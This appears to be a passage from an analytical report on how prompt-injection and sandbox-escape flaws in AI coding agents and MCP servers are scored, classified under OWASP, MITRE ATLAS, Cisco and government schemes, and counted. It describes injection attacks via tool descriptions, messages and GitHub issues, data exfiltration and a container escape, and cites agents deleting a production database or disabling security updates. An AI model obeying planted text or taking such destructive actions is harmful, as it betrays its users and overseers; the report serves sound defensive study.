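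People who assign CWE types often don't use the AI entries, even when prompt injection starts the attack. CVE-2026-26268, a flaw in Cursor, let an attacker-controlled agent change settings that Git later acted on. Intruder lists it under CWE-862, missing authorization. The CVE Program's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) lists another Cursor sandbox escape under CWE-22, path traversal. These choices are sensible because they identify the check that Cursor could fix, but they make it hard to find every flaw that prompt injection can exploit.

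Google and Vercel's records for CoreBreak use CWE-863 (incorrect authorization), while AWS classified its flaw as improper input validation. The Hacker News also found that the record for Vercel's Codex package names the OpenCode package in its description, and that the OpenCode record lists the wrong fixed version in its structured data. Someone searching for this class of flaw would have to look under both weakness types and correct the errors in the records.

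### One CVSS score, worked through

Intruder's *CVE-2026-50549* gives Cursor's symbolic-link flaw a score of 9.3 under CVSS 4.0 and 9.8 under CVSS 3.1. Version 3.1 is easier to follow because it uses a formula, whereas version 4.0 starts from a table of scores for different combinations of conditions.

The first part of the formula measures impact. A high loss of confidentiality has the value 0.56, as do high losses of integrity and availability:

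Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

The second part measures how easy the flaw is to exploit. Cursor's rating assumes an attack over a network (0.85), low complexity (0.77), no privileges (0.85) and no user interaction (0.85):

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. AWS instead assumes a local attack (0.55) that requires user interaction (0.62), which lowers exploitability to about 1.83 and the total to 7.8. INCIBE lists the same score for the AWS flaw.

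The CVSS calculation does not include the number of vendors that share a flaw. If 20 more assistants had the same flaw, Cursor's score would still be 9.8. That is reasonable for a team deciding how soon to update Cursor, but a government agency can learn little from the score about how many developers are exposed.

The score also doesn't reflect how much authority an adopter has given the agent. A flaw in Cursor has the same base score on a student's laptop and on the machine of an engineer who can change a bank's production systems. CVSS 4.0 can record part of this difference. GitHub's rating lists no harm to systems beyond the vulnerable one, and an adopter can change that to high harm, which raises the score from 9.3 to 10.0. The adopter can also set how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter to it. NixOS lists these settings as "Not Defined" for a Cursor flaw. But the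 adopter has to make these adjustments for each vulnerability, and an increase of 0.7 is too small to reflect the difference in the agent's authority on the two machines.

Scores also depend on how the assessor imagines the attack. Amazon's record describes a user opening a malicious workspace, and Amazon rated this as a local attack with some user interaction. Cursor's record describes a malicious agent creating the link itself after a harmless prompt from the user, and GitHub rated this as a network attack without user interaction. The US cybersecurity agency CISA separately judged that attackers could automate the attack on Cursor but not the one on AWS. Cursor's higher score, 9.3 against 8.5, is therefore weak evidence that its users were in more danger.

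Two assessments of the same flaw can differ even more. Intruder lists a score of 9.9 for CVE-2026-26268, based on low complexity and low privileges. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-26268 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) reproduces GitHub's assessment of high complexity and high privileges, which works out at 8.0. It isn't obvious how to rate an attacker who has no account on the machine but can influence an agent that does.

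### OWASP's proposed score for agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to take account of an agent's autonomy and access. Version 0.5, a draft published in 2025, combines two scores:

AIVSS = ((CVSS base score + agentic risk score) ÷ 2) × threat multiplier

The agentic risk score is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tool use and memory. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1, so the total ranges from 0 to 10. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, and lower if they aren't.

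Suppose an adopter gives its Cursor agent an agentic risk score of 6, and the multiplier is 1. The combined score is (9.3 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7.65, so a critical flaw in a moderately autonomous agent looks less serious than it does under CVSS alone, which gives 9.3. With this multiplier, the combined score is higher than the CVSS score only if the agentic score exceeds 9.3. The combined score may help compare two agents that have the same flaw, but it would be a poor guide to which patch to install first.

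AIVSS also rates one flaw in one system, so its score doesn't reflect how many vendors share the flaw. Version 0.5 is a proposed standard, and later drafts can change the formula, so any quoted AIVSS score should include the version.

### Should a systemic class have its own number?

None of these systems gives GhostApproval a number as a class. The best argument for one is that some of the products have no CVE records, so a company that uses Windsurf could search the CVE catalogue for that name and miss GhostApproval. A class record could list all six products, show which had fixes, and note that Anthropic disputed the report. Researchers could add other agents as they tested them, and vendors could say publicly that their products were not affected.

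CWE entries describe types of mistake and don't track which vendors have made them. The OECD monitor covers all six products in one entry, but its summary describes the fixes only as "some vendors have patched the issue", without the vendor names and version numbers an administrator needs.

One argument against giving a class of flaws its own number is that it's unclear who would decide what belongs to the class. CoreBreak might be one class or several, and a vendor could reasonably object to appearing in a record for a flaw that it says its product doesn't have. A class number also wouldn't correspond to a single patched version, so a scanner couldn't use it to tell whether a machine is safe. If people used it in place of individual numbers, they might assume that one vendor's fix had fixed every vendor's product. The Hacker News warns against a similar mistake within a single product, because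 Google's CVE-2026-18236 covers only one of the two CoreBreak flaws in its Agent Development Kit.

Linking related CVE records would be a modest improvement that requires no new numbers. The CVE rules already recommend that CNAs explain how related numbers are connected when this would be useful, and they allow other identifiers among a record's references. Cursor's record links only to Cursor's own advisory. If it and the AWS record both linked to Wiz's report, a reader of either record could find the other.

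Claude Code, Augment and Windsurf had no record to link from in Wiz's table, so links can't help with them. A class record would add the most for those products, provided it supplemented the individual CVE numbers and gave each product's status separately.

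## How do OWASP, MITRE and government agencies classify these risks?

OWASP, MITRE and several governments' security agencies publish security categories for AI agents, but they classify different things. OWASP lists risks, which combine a cause with the harm it may do. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists attack techniques, and the agencies group the concerns an organisation should consider before it deploys an agent. All of these schemes are voluntary for most organisations. Similar flaws in Cursor and Windsurf can fall into one category even if only one of them has a CVE number, but a shared category doesn't establish that the flaws have the same root cause.

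### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with help from more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. Each category's code begins with ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that produced the list. The incidents in the table come from the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

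| Category | What goes wrong | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, agent goal hijack | An attacker's text gives the agent a new aim | EchoLeak, a data leak through Microsoft's Copilot |
| ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Amazon Q |
| ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | None |
| ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party tool, plugin or agent changes how the agent behaves | GitHub MCP exploit |
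| ASI05, unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06, memory and context poisoning | Planted text in memory affects later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08, cascading failures | One bad output sets off failures in connected agents | None |
| ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation | A user trusts the agent's explanation and approves something harmful | None |
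| ASI10, rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit's agent, which deleted a production database |

OWASP chose the categories using incidents and expert opinion. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) lists NIST (the US standards institute), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AWS, Microsoft and JPMorgan among the organisations OWASP consulted. A review board included people from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco and the security company Zenity. Such a broad group makes the list less likely to favour one vendor, although several members' employers sell agents or security products. One NIST employee sat on the board, but the list is not a NIST standard.

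The launch post names incidents for only six of the ten risks, although it says of all ten, "These are not theoretical risks". At least two of the incidents were demonstrations by security researchers. The evidence has grown since then. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP's 2026 report on agentic security links CVEs, vendor advisories or breach reports to nearly every category of agentic risk.

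### Tool misuse, privileges, supply chains and code execution

Tool misuse (ASI02) covers cases where an agent stays within its permissions but does harm with a legitimate tool. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* gives deleting valuable data as an example and lists ambiguous instructions among the causes, so misuse doesn't require an attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker words a request to clean up old items so that the agent treats valid records as old, deletes them and emails the data out. Each call passes the permission check. To stop this, the harness would also have to check which records the request covers and whether their contents may leave the company.

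According to the security vendor Indusface, misuse that involves inherited credentials belongs under ASI03 rather than ASI02, and misuse that leads to unintended code execution belongs under ASI05. ASI04 also becomes relevant if the tool definitions come from outside MCP servers. ASI02 is therefore partly defined by what the neighbouring categories don't cover.

Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) occurs when an agent has more authority than its task requires, often because it picked up someone else's credential. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful GitHub token. When the assistant hands over a task, the token leaks to a less privileged agent, which he calls a confused deputy. An attacker who can send requests to that second agent can then make a private repository public. The fix differs from the one for the MCP servers that skip a consent screen, because the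 missing check here is on the handover. If the token had worked only for one workflow, the second agent could not have used it.

Supply chain attacks (ASI04) also affect other software, but agents can load tools and prompts while they run. Microsoft's summary of the category includes tampered registries and update channels, so Plugin4Shell clearly fits. The category also covers postmark-mcp, which Help Net Security describes as the first malicious MCP server that researchers found in the wild. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding one line that stole data. Reviewing the first version would not have protected a customer who then accepted updates automatically.

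The GitHub case is a poor example of this category, even though OWASP's launch post uses it as one. The server was GitHub's own, and nobody had tampered with it. It could read issues that outsiders had filed, and the agent followed instructions in one of them. The NSA discusses the same research as a permissions problem, because users gave the tools blanket access to public and private repositories. That access points to ASI03, while the instructions in the issue point to ASI01. A company that read the label as advice might vet its suppliers more carefully, but that would not have helped here, since GitHub would presumably have passed.

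Unexpected code execution (ASI05) combines two different mistakes. In Sotiropoulos's example, AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, read a web page containing instructions to download and run a script. It followed them, and the script escaped from a badly configured container. Validating an argument would not have been enough, because AutoGPT was supposed to run commands. Its users needed better isolation. ASI05 also covers shell execution triggered by poisoned input, which can be ordinary command injection (CWE-78) that the tool's developer can fix.

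GhostApproval could also let an attacker run code, so a reviewer might file it under ASI05 as well. It is fixed by resolving a file path, which would not fix the AutoGPT flaw. Because OWASP groups some flaws by their effect, two flaws with the same ASI code may not belong to the same systemic class.

CoreBreak is harder to place on the list because most of OWASP's descriptions begin with someone influencing the agent's decisions, and several CoreBreak attacks never involved the model. ASI03 is probably the closest match, because a forged approval gives a tool call authority that nobody granted.

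### How the agentic list relates to OWASP's other lists

OWASP also has a Top 10 for MCP, which is still in beta. Its introduction mentions risks, such as "covert channel abuse", that don't appear among the ten category titles, another sign that the list is unfinished. A third list covers applications built on language models, whether or not they act as agents. OWASP released its latest edition in August 2026.

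The table lists the nearest equivalents for the four categories above, based on their descriptions. OWASP's own mappings between the lists may divide the categories differently.

| Agentic list | MCP list | Language-model list (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse (ASI02) | No close equivalent | Excessive agency |
| Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Exposed tokens and secrets (MCP01), expanding permissions (MCP02), weak authentication and authorization (MCP07) | Excessive agency |
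| Supply chain (ASI04) | Tool poisoning (MCP03), tampered dependencies (MCP04) | Supply chain |
| Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | Command injection (MCP05) | Improper output handling |

The remaining MCP categories are prompt injection through content (MCP06), missing audit records (MCP08), shadow servers (MCP09) and over-sharing of context (MCP10). Shadow servers are those that staff run without the organisation's approval. Shadow servers and missing audit records are not flaws in a product's code, so a software patch cannot fix them.

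OWASP's definition of tool poisoning (MCP03) is broader than Invariant Labs' original one because it covers compromised tool outputs as well as instructions in a tool's description. Malicious text in an output could fall under MCP03 or MCP06, so two analysts could count the same incident differently. Descriptions and outputs are worth distinguishing because a client can detect a changed description by comparing it with the approved one. It can't check outputs this way, since they are supposed to change.

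SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives OWASP's language-model list in order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling.

This was the first edition to test the experts' ranking against incident data, which OWASP (2026) says covered thousands of real incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by incident counts alone. OWASP kept it in first place, explaining that few clean cases reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop injection.

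That may be true, but the same argument could justify a high rank for any risk with few recorded incidents. The databases may also record an injection by its result, such as a data leak, which would lower the count even if defenders had prevented no attacks. Either way, the first-place ranking is based on practitioners' judgment.

The case for excessive agency is stronger. This risk, in which an application gives the model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, says experts and incident records agree most clearly on this risk. His company sells protection against it, but OWASP's own account of the new list also emphasises limiting what agents can access and do.

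Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without validating it, fell from fifth place to tenth. It can cause command injection. The ranking covers chatbots as well as agents, so the lower rank doesn't mean the problem is minor for coding assistants.

### Why OWASP ties prompt injection to six categories

Prompt injection is a separate category in OWASP's language-model list, but the agentic list has no category with that name. According to Help Net Security, OWASP maps the technique to six of the agentic list's ten categories.

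OWASP gives the same explanation as Willison, that a model can't reliably tell instructions from data. Injected text can therefore influence whatever the model decides next. A chatbot mainly decides how to answer. An agent also decides which tool to call, what code to write and what to save in memory, so the same technique can lead to goal hijacking, tool misuse, code execution or a poisoned memory.

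Help Net Security doesn't name the six categories. Sotiropoulos mentions planted or injected text in connection with at least eight, including cascading failures and rogue agents, so the total depends on how direct the link to injection has to be. Injection is linked to so many agentic categories because they mostly describe what happens after it succeeds. An analyst who records only the category therefore leaves out how the attack began.

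### Techniques in MITRE ATLAS and Cisco's framework

ATLAS is MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks, it groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage of an attack. The techniques include direct and indirect prompt injection, and exfiltration through an agent's tool calls, in which the attacker gets the agent to send data out using a tool it is allowed to use.

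An analyst can use ATLAS to describe an attack as a sequence of techniques, which suits agents better than choosing a single risk. For example, the sequence might start with an injected instruction and end with a tool call that leaks a file. But it describes the attacker's actions, not which check the product lacked. ATLAS has no legal force. Its influence comes from security teams using its names, and OWASP links its 2026 language-model list to those names.

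Cisco has a similar scheme with more levels. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The lowest level, procedures, covers the specific instructions and tools attackers use. The report doesn't count these because there are too many and they change too quickly. The framework also has 25 categories of harmful content, and a separate taxonomy for MCP with 14 threat types in four groups.

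Goal hijacking, for example, is an objective (OB-001), and direct prompt injection (AITech-1.1) is one of four main techniques for achieving it. The taxonomy assigns each technique to one objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique can serve several.

Objective OB-004, communication compromise, includes impersonating users and tampering with tool calls. It describes CoreBreak better than any of OWASP's ten agentic categories because it covers attacks that don't depend on manipulating the model.

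Chang and colleagues compare Cisco's framework with ATLAS, OWASP's lists and NIST's taxonomy on seven dimensions, such as supply chains and content safety. Cisco's framework gets a "Yes" on all seven, and no other scheme gets more than one. The comparison is a weak test because Cisco chose the dimensions, and they closely match its framework's design principles. ATLAS gets a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, which seems too harsh because it has entries about agents' tool calls.

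### The Five Eyes agencies' five categories

Security agencies published joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). Six agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), including the NSA, wrote the guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates them with invented scenarios.

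**Privilege risks** come from giving an agent too much authority. In one scenario, a company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments.

**Design and configuration risks** come from decisions made before an attack. For example, a customer-support agent checks a third-party component's permissions only at startup. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent still acts on the old permissions. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

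**Behaviour risks** include an agent pursuing a goal in a way nobody intended, such as turning off security updates to keep a server running, and attackers manipulating an agent through prompt injection.

**Structural risks** arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. Tools can send instructions back to the model, and a misleading tool description can make an agent choose the wrong tool. An error in one agent can spread to others that accept its output as true.

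**Accountability risks** are the fifth category. In the procurement scenario, for example, the attacker acts through the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the company notices the fraud late.

The behaviour scenario shows how much these categories overlap. Someone outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. It did what the user asked and its permissions allowed it, so the fault lies less in its behaviour than in the lack of a check on whether this user was allowed to order the deletion. The guidance describes the same pattern under privilege risks, where a low-privileged user gets a high-privileged agent to act for them.

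The agencies acknowledge that the categories aren't separate, and ASIS International quotes their conclusion that such problems "can interact in unpredictable ways". The scheme works well enough as a checklist for an organisation planning to use agents, but it would be a poor way to count flaws, because two careful people could file the same flaw under different headings. The guidance is official advice from five governments but has no legal force of its own, and its scenarios illustrate the problems without showing how often each one occurs.

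### The NSA's eight concerns about MCP

The NSA's paper on MCP, published later in May, lists eight concerns that cover both gaps in the protocol and mistakes by the people who use it.

| Concern | Example |
|---|---|
| Access control | A server and client can't exchange role-based permissions when they connect |
| Insecure context or data serialization | A prompt or piece of code hides in structured data, and the receiving software processes it |
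| Poor approval workflows | A server the user has already approved gains new abilities without asking again |
| Token or session security | Someone reuses a valid access token that should have expired |
| Misconfigurations and poor implementation | One server handles several tasks without keeping their data apart |
| Inconsistent behaviours | Two agents read the same request differently because of earlier context |
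| Poor or missing audit logs | Investigators can't reconstruct what an agent did |
| Denial of service and fatigue | Legitimate but very complex tasks exhaust a server |

The NSA's warning against treating such risks as isolated problems applies to the three listed just before it: agents that call new tools while running, agents that assume one another's output is valid, and context that leaks between tasks. It doesn't cover all eight concerns, so it isn't evidence that every flaw in an MCP product is systemic. For example, an operator can add audit logs to one server without waiting for anyone else.

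The paper also differs in emphasis from the joint guidance. The six agencies want organisations to manage agent security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, while the NSA says agents create "novel and systemic risks" that established defences don't adequately address. The two positions are compatible, because an organisation can use its existing procedures for access and incident response while recognising that they won't stop a model from following instructions in a stranger's message.

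The NSA issues security specifications for US national security systems, the Department of War and defence contractors, so its views carry particular weight there, while for everyone else the paper is advice. The paper gives no method for choosing its eight concerns, but it supports them with documented cases, including the WhatsApp demonstration.

### NIST and other standards bodies

NIST's main contribution is AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. It covers every stage of a model's life from training onwards and includes indirect prompt injection. Chang and colleagues rate its coverage of agents and tools as partial and note that NIST doesn't claim the terminology is exhaustive. NIST has also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10* dates to February 2026.

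The European standards body ETSI has baseline security requirements for AI, which according to Sotiropoulos include an implementation guide he wrote for the British government's AI security code. These requirements complement the OWASP lists because they specify what developers should do and don't sort flaws into types. The same is true of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The NSA cites work on MCP by the Coalition for Secure AI, which is hosted by the standards consortium OASIS, because that work covers closely related concerns about trust boundaries and the misuse of agents.

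OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and frameworks from NIST and ISO. A compliance officer can use it to find which existing control addresses tool misuse, for example. A link doesn't mean the control is enough, or that two frameworks define the problem the same way.

Writers on agent security also often cite the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that OWASP consulted on the agentic list. Its research notes are less authoritative than its reviewed publications because it labels the notes as AI-assisted. A classification that appears only in a note needs support from another source.

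### One attack under every scheme

The WhatsApp demonstration is a useful test because Invariant Labs ran it in two versions, first with a poisoned tool description on a malicious server and then with only a malicious WhatsApp message. Of the organisations below, only the NSA discusses the demonstration, and it discusses only the first version. The other labels are inferences from the organisations' definitions.

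| Scheme | What it classifies | Poisoned tool description | Malicious message alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP agentic list | Risks | Goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), supply chain (ASI04) | Goal hijack, tool misuse |
| OWASP MCP list | Risks | Tool poisoning (MCP03) | Prompt injection through content (MCP06) |
| OWASP language-model list | Risks | Prompt injection, information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain | Prompt injection, information disclosure, excessive agency |
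| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration through a tool call | The same |
| Cisco | Objectives and techniques | Goal hijacking (OB-001) | The same |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks | Indirect prompt injection | The same |
| Five Eyes guidance | Risks | Structural, behaviour and privilege risks | Behaviour and privilege risks |
| NSA paper on MCP | Concerns and real cases | Poor approval workflows, access control | Insecure context or data serialization |

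An incident report can include three of these labels without conflict because each describes a different part of the attack. Indirect prompt injection is how the attacker gained control, tool misuse is what the agent then did, and information disclosure is the harm to the user. ASI09, which covers misplaced trust in an agent, is a more doubtful addition. OWASP's description is about agents whose explanations are too persuasive, but here the user approved a message after Cursor's dialog failed to show most of it.

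Other labels imply different remedies. If the poisoned description is a supply chain problem, the adopter should vet its servers. If it is an approval failure, the client's maker should show users what has changed. If it is a privilege problem, the agent needs narrower permissions. Vetting servers and tracking changes to descriptions would both have failed in the second version, because the only server was the trusted one and its descriptions hadn't changed. Narrower permissions would have helped in both versions, because an agent that could message only people the user had named could not have sent anything to the attacker's number.

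The schemes that classify techniques, including ATLAS, give both versions the same label, while OWASP's MCP list separates them. Grouping them suits a researcher measuring how often agents obey planted text. A client developer deciding whether to track changes to tool descriptions needs the separate labels, because tracking changes stops only one of the two.

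## How many such flaws are known, and how many have been exploited?

None of the main published counts measures how many flaws different vendors' agents share. CVE numbers are a poor substitute because GhostApproval had two CVE numbers for six products when Wiz published, and Digital Matters found none for Plugin4Shell.

The totals people usually cite cover agents and tools in general. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, tested MCP servers directly, while He and colleagues collected CVE records about MCP. Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* (2026) combines a CVE count with a server scan. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (AIRQ), rated 100 agents. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* counts advisories by project, and Help Net Security repeats those figures.

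| Source | Sample | What it counts | Method | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 119 CVE records from a keyword search | 24 vulnerabilities in MCP software | Manual filtering | The authors work at Visa and at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 open-source MCP servers | 253 flaws in 118 servers | Automated tests, then manual review | University researchers evaluating their own tool |
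| Reco, CVE count | The US National Vulnerability Database | 637 vulnerabilities in agents and language-model tools | Database review | Sells security for AI agents |
| Reco, server scan | 500 published MCP servers | What each server is able to do | Analysis of the packages | As above |
| Neelou and colleagues | 100 agents in ten classes | Risk scores | Review of public evidence | All three work with Adversa AI, a security vendor |
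| OWASP | 53 GitHub repositories | Security advisories per project | GitHub data | Nonprofit, with contributors from security vendors |

Confirmed attacks make a much shorter list. The best-documented ones used malicious packages, which a count of vulnerabilities can miss.

### The 24 MCP records

He and colleagues searched records from January 2025 to February 2026. They found 119 results, of which 108 remained after they removed duplicates and inactive entries. Of those 108, 72 had descriptions that did not clearly refer to the AI protocol, eight mentioned it only in passing, and four were incomplete or unconfirmed.

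Of the remaining 24 vulnerabilities, 14 are rated critical and seven high. He et al. suggest that MCP servers' access to files and databases makes their flaws more harmful. Researchers may also be more likely to report severe flaws than trivial ones, which would raise the share of severe ratings.

Seven records involve command injection, five involve path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder), and four involve other remote code execution. Eleven of the flaws are in servers, eight in clients, and five in development kits. Poor input validation contributed to 18, weak access control to four, and gaps in the protocol to three. Two records have two of these causes, and one has none.

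One of the five development-kit flaws (CVE-2025-66414) was in the TypeScript kit, which originally left turned off a protection that stops malicious websites from reaching MCP servers on a visitor's machine. Version 1.24.0 turned it on, which helped every product that upgraded.

He and colleagues conclude that the concentration of familiar flaws reflects missing security requirements in the specification "rather than isolated developer error". But they attribute only three of the 24 flaws to protocol gaps, which gives this conclusion limited support. A stricter specification might also have prevented some of the input-validation failures, but the dataset can't show whether it would have.

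The count is also incomplete. It stops before OX Security's April announcement and all the summer disclosures, and it leaves out attacks without a CVE number, such as tool poisoning. It also omits two severe MCP flaws from 2025 that the paper cites, CVE-2025-6514 and CVE-2025-49596, although according to the abstract the filtering kept all known high-severity cases from public advisories. So 24 is a minimum even for MCP flaws with CVE numbers in that period.

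The dates are also a problem. Fourteen records are dated January 2025, largely because the sources gave only a year and the software filled in 1 January. He and colleagues recognise this but still see a burst of seven records in January 2026. They report that 20 of the 24 records have only a year. Three of the other four date from September and December 2025, so at least six of the seven January 2026 dates must also be placeholders. The yearly totals are safer to use, with 17 records for 2025 and seven for the first two months of 2026.

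The total can vary widely depending on how flaws are selected. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) identified 35 flaws in open-source MCP servers from 116 CVE entries, while the dataset of He and colleagues contains 11 server flaws. Adding advisories and bug reports from 100 GitHub projects raised the paper's total to 53 flaws in 45 servers.

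### The same tests on 273 servers

CVE records cover only what someone has found and reported. Ananto and colleagues instead examined every server in their sample with similar care. Their program, ToFu, reads a tool's description and infers what the tool should refuse to do. For instance, if the description says an argument names a file in the workspace, the tool shouldn't open files elsewhere. ToFu then sends the tool hostile values for 60 seconds and records whether the tool accepts them or does something unsafe. A language model helps choose among 74 checks, but it doesn't decide whether the tool failed.

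The researchers began with 13,875 catalogue entries and kept GitHub projects written in Python or JavaScript with at least ten stars. They then tried to get the servers running, but many would not install or needed an account with an outside service. In the end, 273 servers had at least one working tool.

ToFu reported 508 candidate flaws. Manual review removed 103 that were not vulnerabilities and 152 duplicates, leaving 253 flaws in 118 servers, or 43% of those sampled. The flaws affected 343 tools, probably nearer to a quarter of the tools tested than to a tenth. The lower share comes from the paper's total of 3,405 tools, but many of these never ran, and ToFu executed only about 1,500 in each of three later repeat runs.

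Most of the flaws are less serious than the total suggests. In 115 cases, the tool returned hostile text without neutralising it, which matters mainly if something else, such as a web page, later treats that text as code. Another 58 let an attacker insert misleading text into a log. Only three were command injection, the most common type in the CVE dataset. Researchers may tend to seek CVE numbers for serious flaws, whereas ToFu records everything its checks can detect, which would explain the difference.

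The 64 path traversal flaws are the best candidates for a systemic class, because the same kind of fix would work for all of them. Each tool should resolve the path and check that it is inside the permitted folder. Ananto and colleagues describe the problem more broadly as "a systemic trust failure at the LLM-tool boundary", in which tools trust arguments because a model produced them. That is a fair warning to developers, but it covers flaws that need quite different fixes.

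The study also ran five other analysers on the same 273 servers. Cisco's scanner flagged 46 of them, VIPER-MCP 48, ToolFuzz 92 and CodeQL 95. A code audit by Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119, about as many as ToFu, but only 71 servers were on both lists. At least one of the six analysers flagged 206 servers, or three-quarters of the sample.

Much of the disagreement concerns what counts as a flaw. One server is designed to run AppleScript, a language for automating Macs. VIPER-MCP got it to run a command and recorded an exploit, while ToFu reported nothing because the tool is meant to run scripts. CodeQL raised 59 alerts about the code of a Google Workspace server. ToFu found no flaws in that server, but it could get only one of the tools to work without a Google account.

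Results also vary between runs of the same analyser. ToFu's three repeat runs found 436, 428 and 427 candidate flaws, but only 342 appeared in all three.

Review matters even more when a language model does the searching. *Hunt Them All*, from Trend Micro, which sells security products, describes a scan of 19,000 MCP servers in which an agent based on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass to remove obvious hallucinations left just over 15,000. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then reviewed a random sample of 2,287 and upheld 438 (19%) for people to check. The Claude agent may have rejected some real flaws, but the original total was clearly not a count of confirmed ones.

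### Capabilities, scores and advisories

Reco's 637 vulnerabilities probably go back to 2023, although its page dates them from January 2025 onward. The same page gives a figure of 525 for the past 18 months. Infosecurity Magazine gives rates of fewer than five a month during 2023 and 2024, and about 29 a month since January 2025. Eighteen months at 29 a month comes to 522, close to Reco's 525, and the other 112 vulnerabilities spread over 2023 and 2024 come to 4.7 a month.

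The scan of 500 servers from npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, measured what the servers can do. Half can run shell commands. Reco says 62% can both read local data and reach the internet, and two in five can do all three. Infosecurity Magazine gives 62% as the share with all three abilities, which is impossible if only half can run shell commands.

These abilities are not necessarily flaws, since a server that runs commands needs a shell. The figures on authentication come closer to counting flaws. Just over a quarter of the servers expose a network endpoint, and half of those, or roughly one in eight of all the servers, ship without authentication. The report's other data are anonymised records from 62 large enterprises, according to *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (Lagonsin, 2026), and concern unsupervised AI tools rather than flaws.

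AIRQ found the lethal trifecta in 98 of the 100 agents it scored. Neelou and colleagues infer that "One hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production." Their method doesn't support a claim that strong, because they scored the agents from public evidence about default settings and did not attack all 100. HarnessRisk did run attacks, and many of them failed.

AIRQ also reports that 83% of claimed defences lack public evidence. Neelou explains in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* that confidential vendor documents don't count as public evidence. Some of those defences may work well, but buyers can't confirm that from public information.

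Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) calls the rating independent. People from Cisco, CrowdStrike and NIST contributed, and the scoring rules are public. But Adversa AI led the project and sells AI security, so a finding that most agents need more protection suits its business. Reco's findings likewise suit its own business.

OWASP's counts come from an April 2026 snapshot, according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*. The workflow platform n8n had the most advisories, with 57. Claude Code had 22, AutoGPT 15, Dify 13 and Roo-Code 11. OWASP doesn't sell security products, though OWASP (2025) lists cybersecurity and AI companies among the contributors to its agentic Top 10.

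### Why the totals cannot be added or compared

Adding the totals would count some flaws more than once. A flaw in Claude Code with both an advisory and a CVE number could be among both OWASP's 22 and Reco's 637, and could also raise Claude Code's AIRQ score. The sum would also mix vulnerabilities with abilities and risk ratings.

Even studies of MCP servers differ in what they count as a server. *Exposed by Design* (2026) compares earlier work in a table whose "scale" column may refer to running servers, registry entries or code repositories. Li and Gao analyzed 67,057 registry entries, far more than the study of 273 servers, but they searched the entries for patterns without running anything. Code in a repository can also differ from the deployed server, because the operator may use an older version or different settings.

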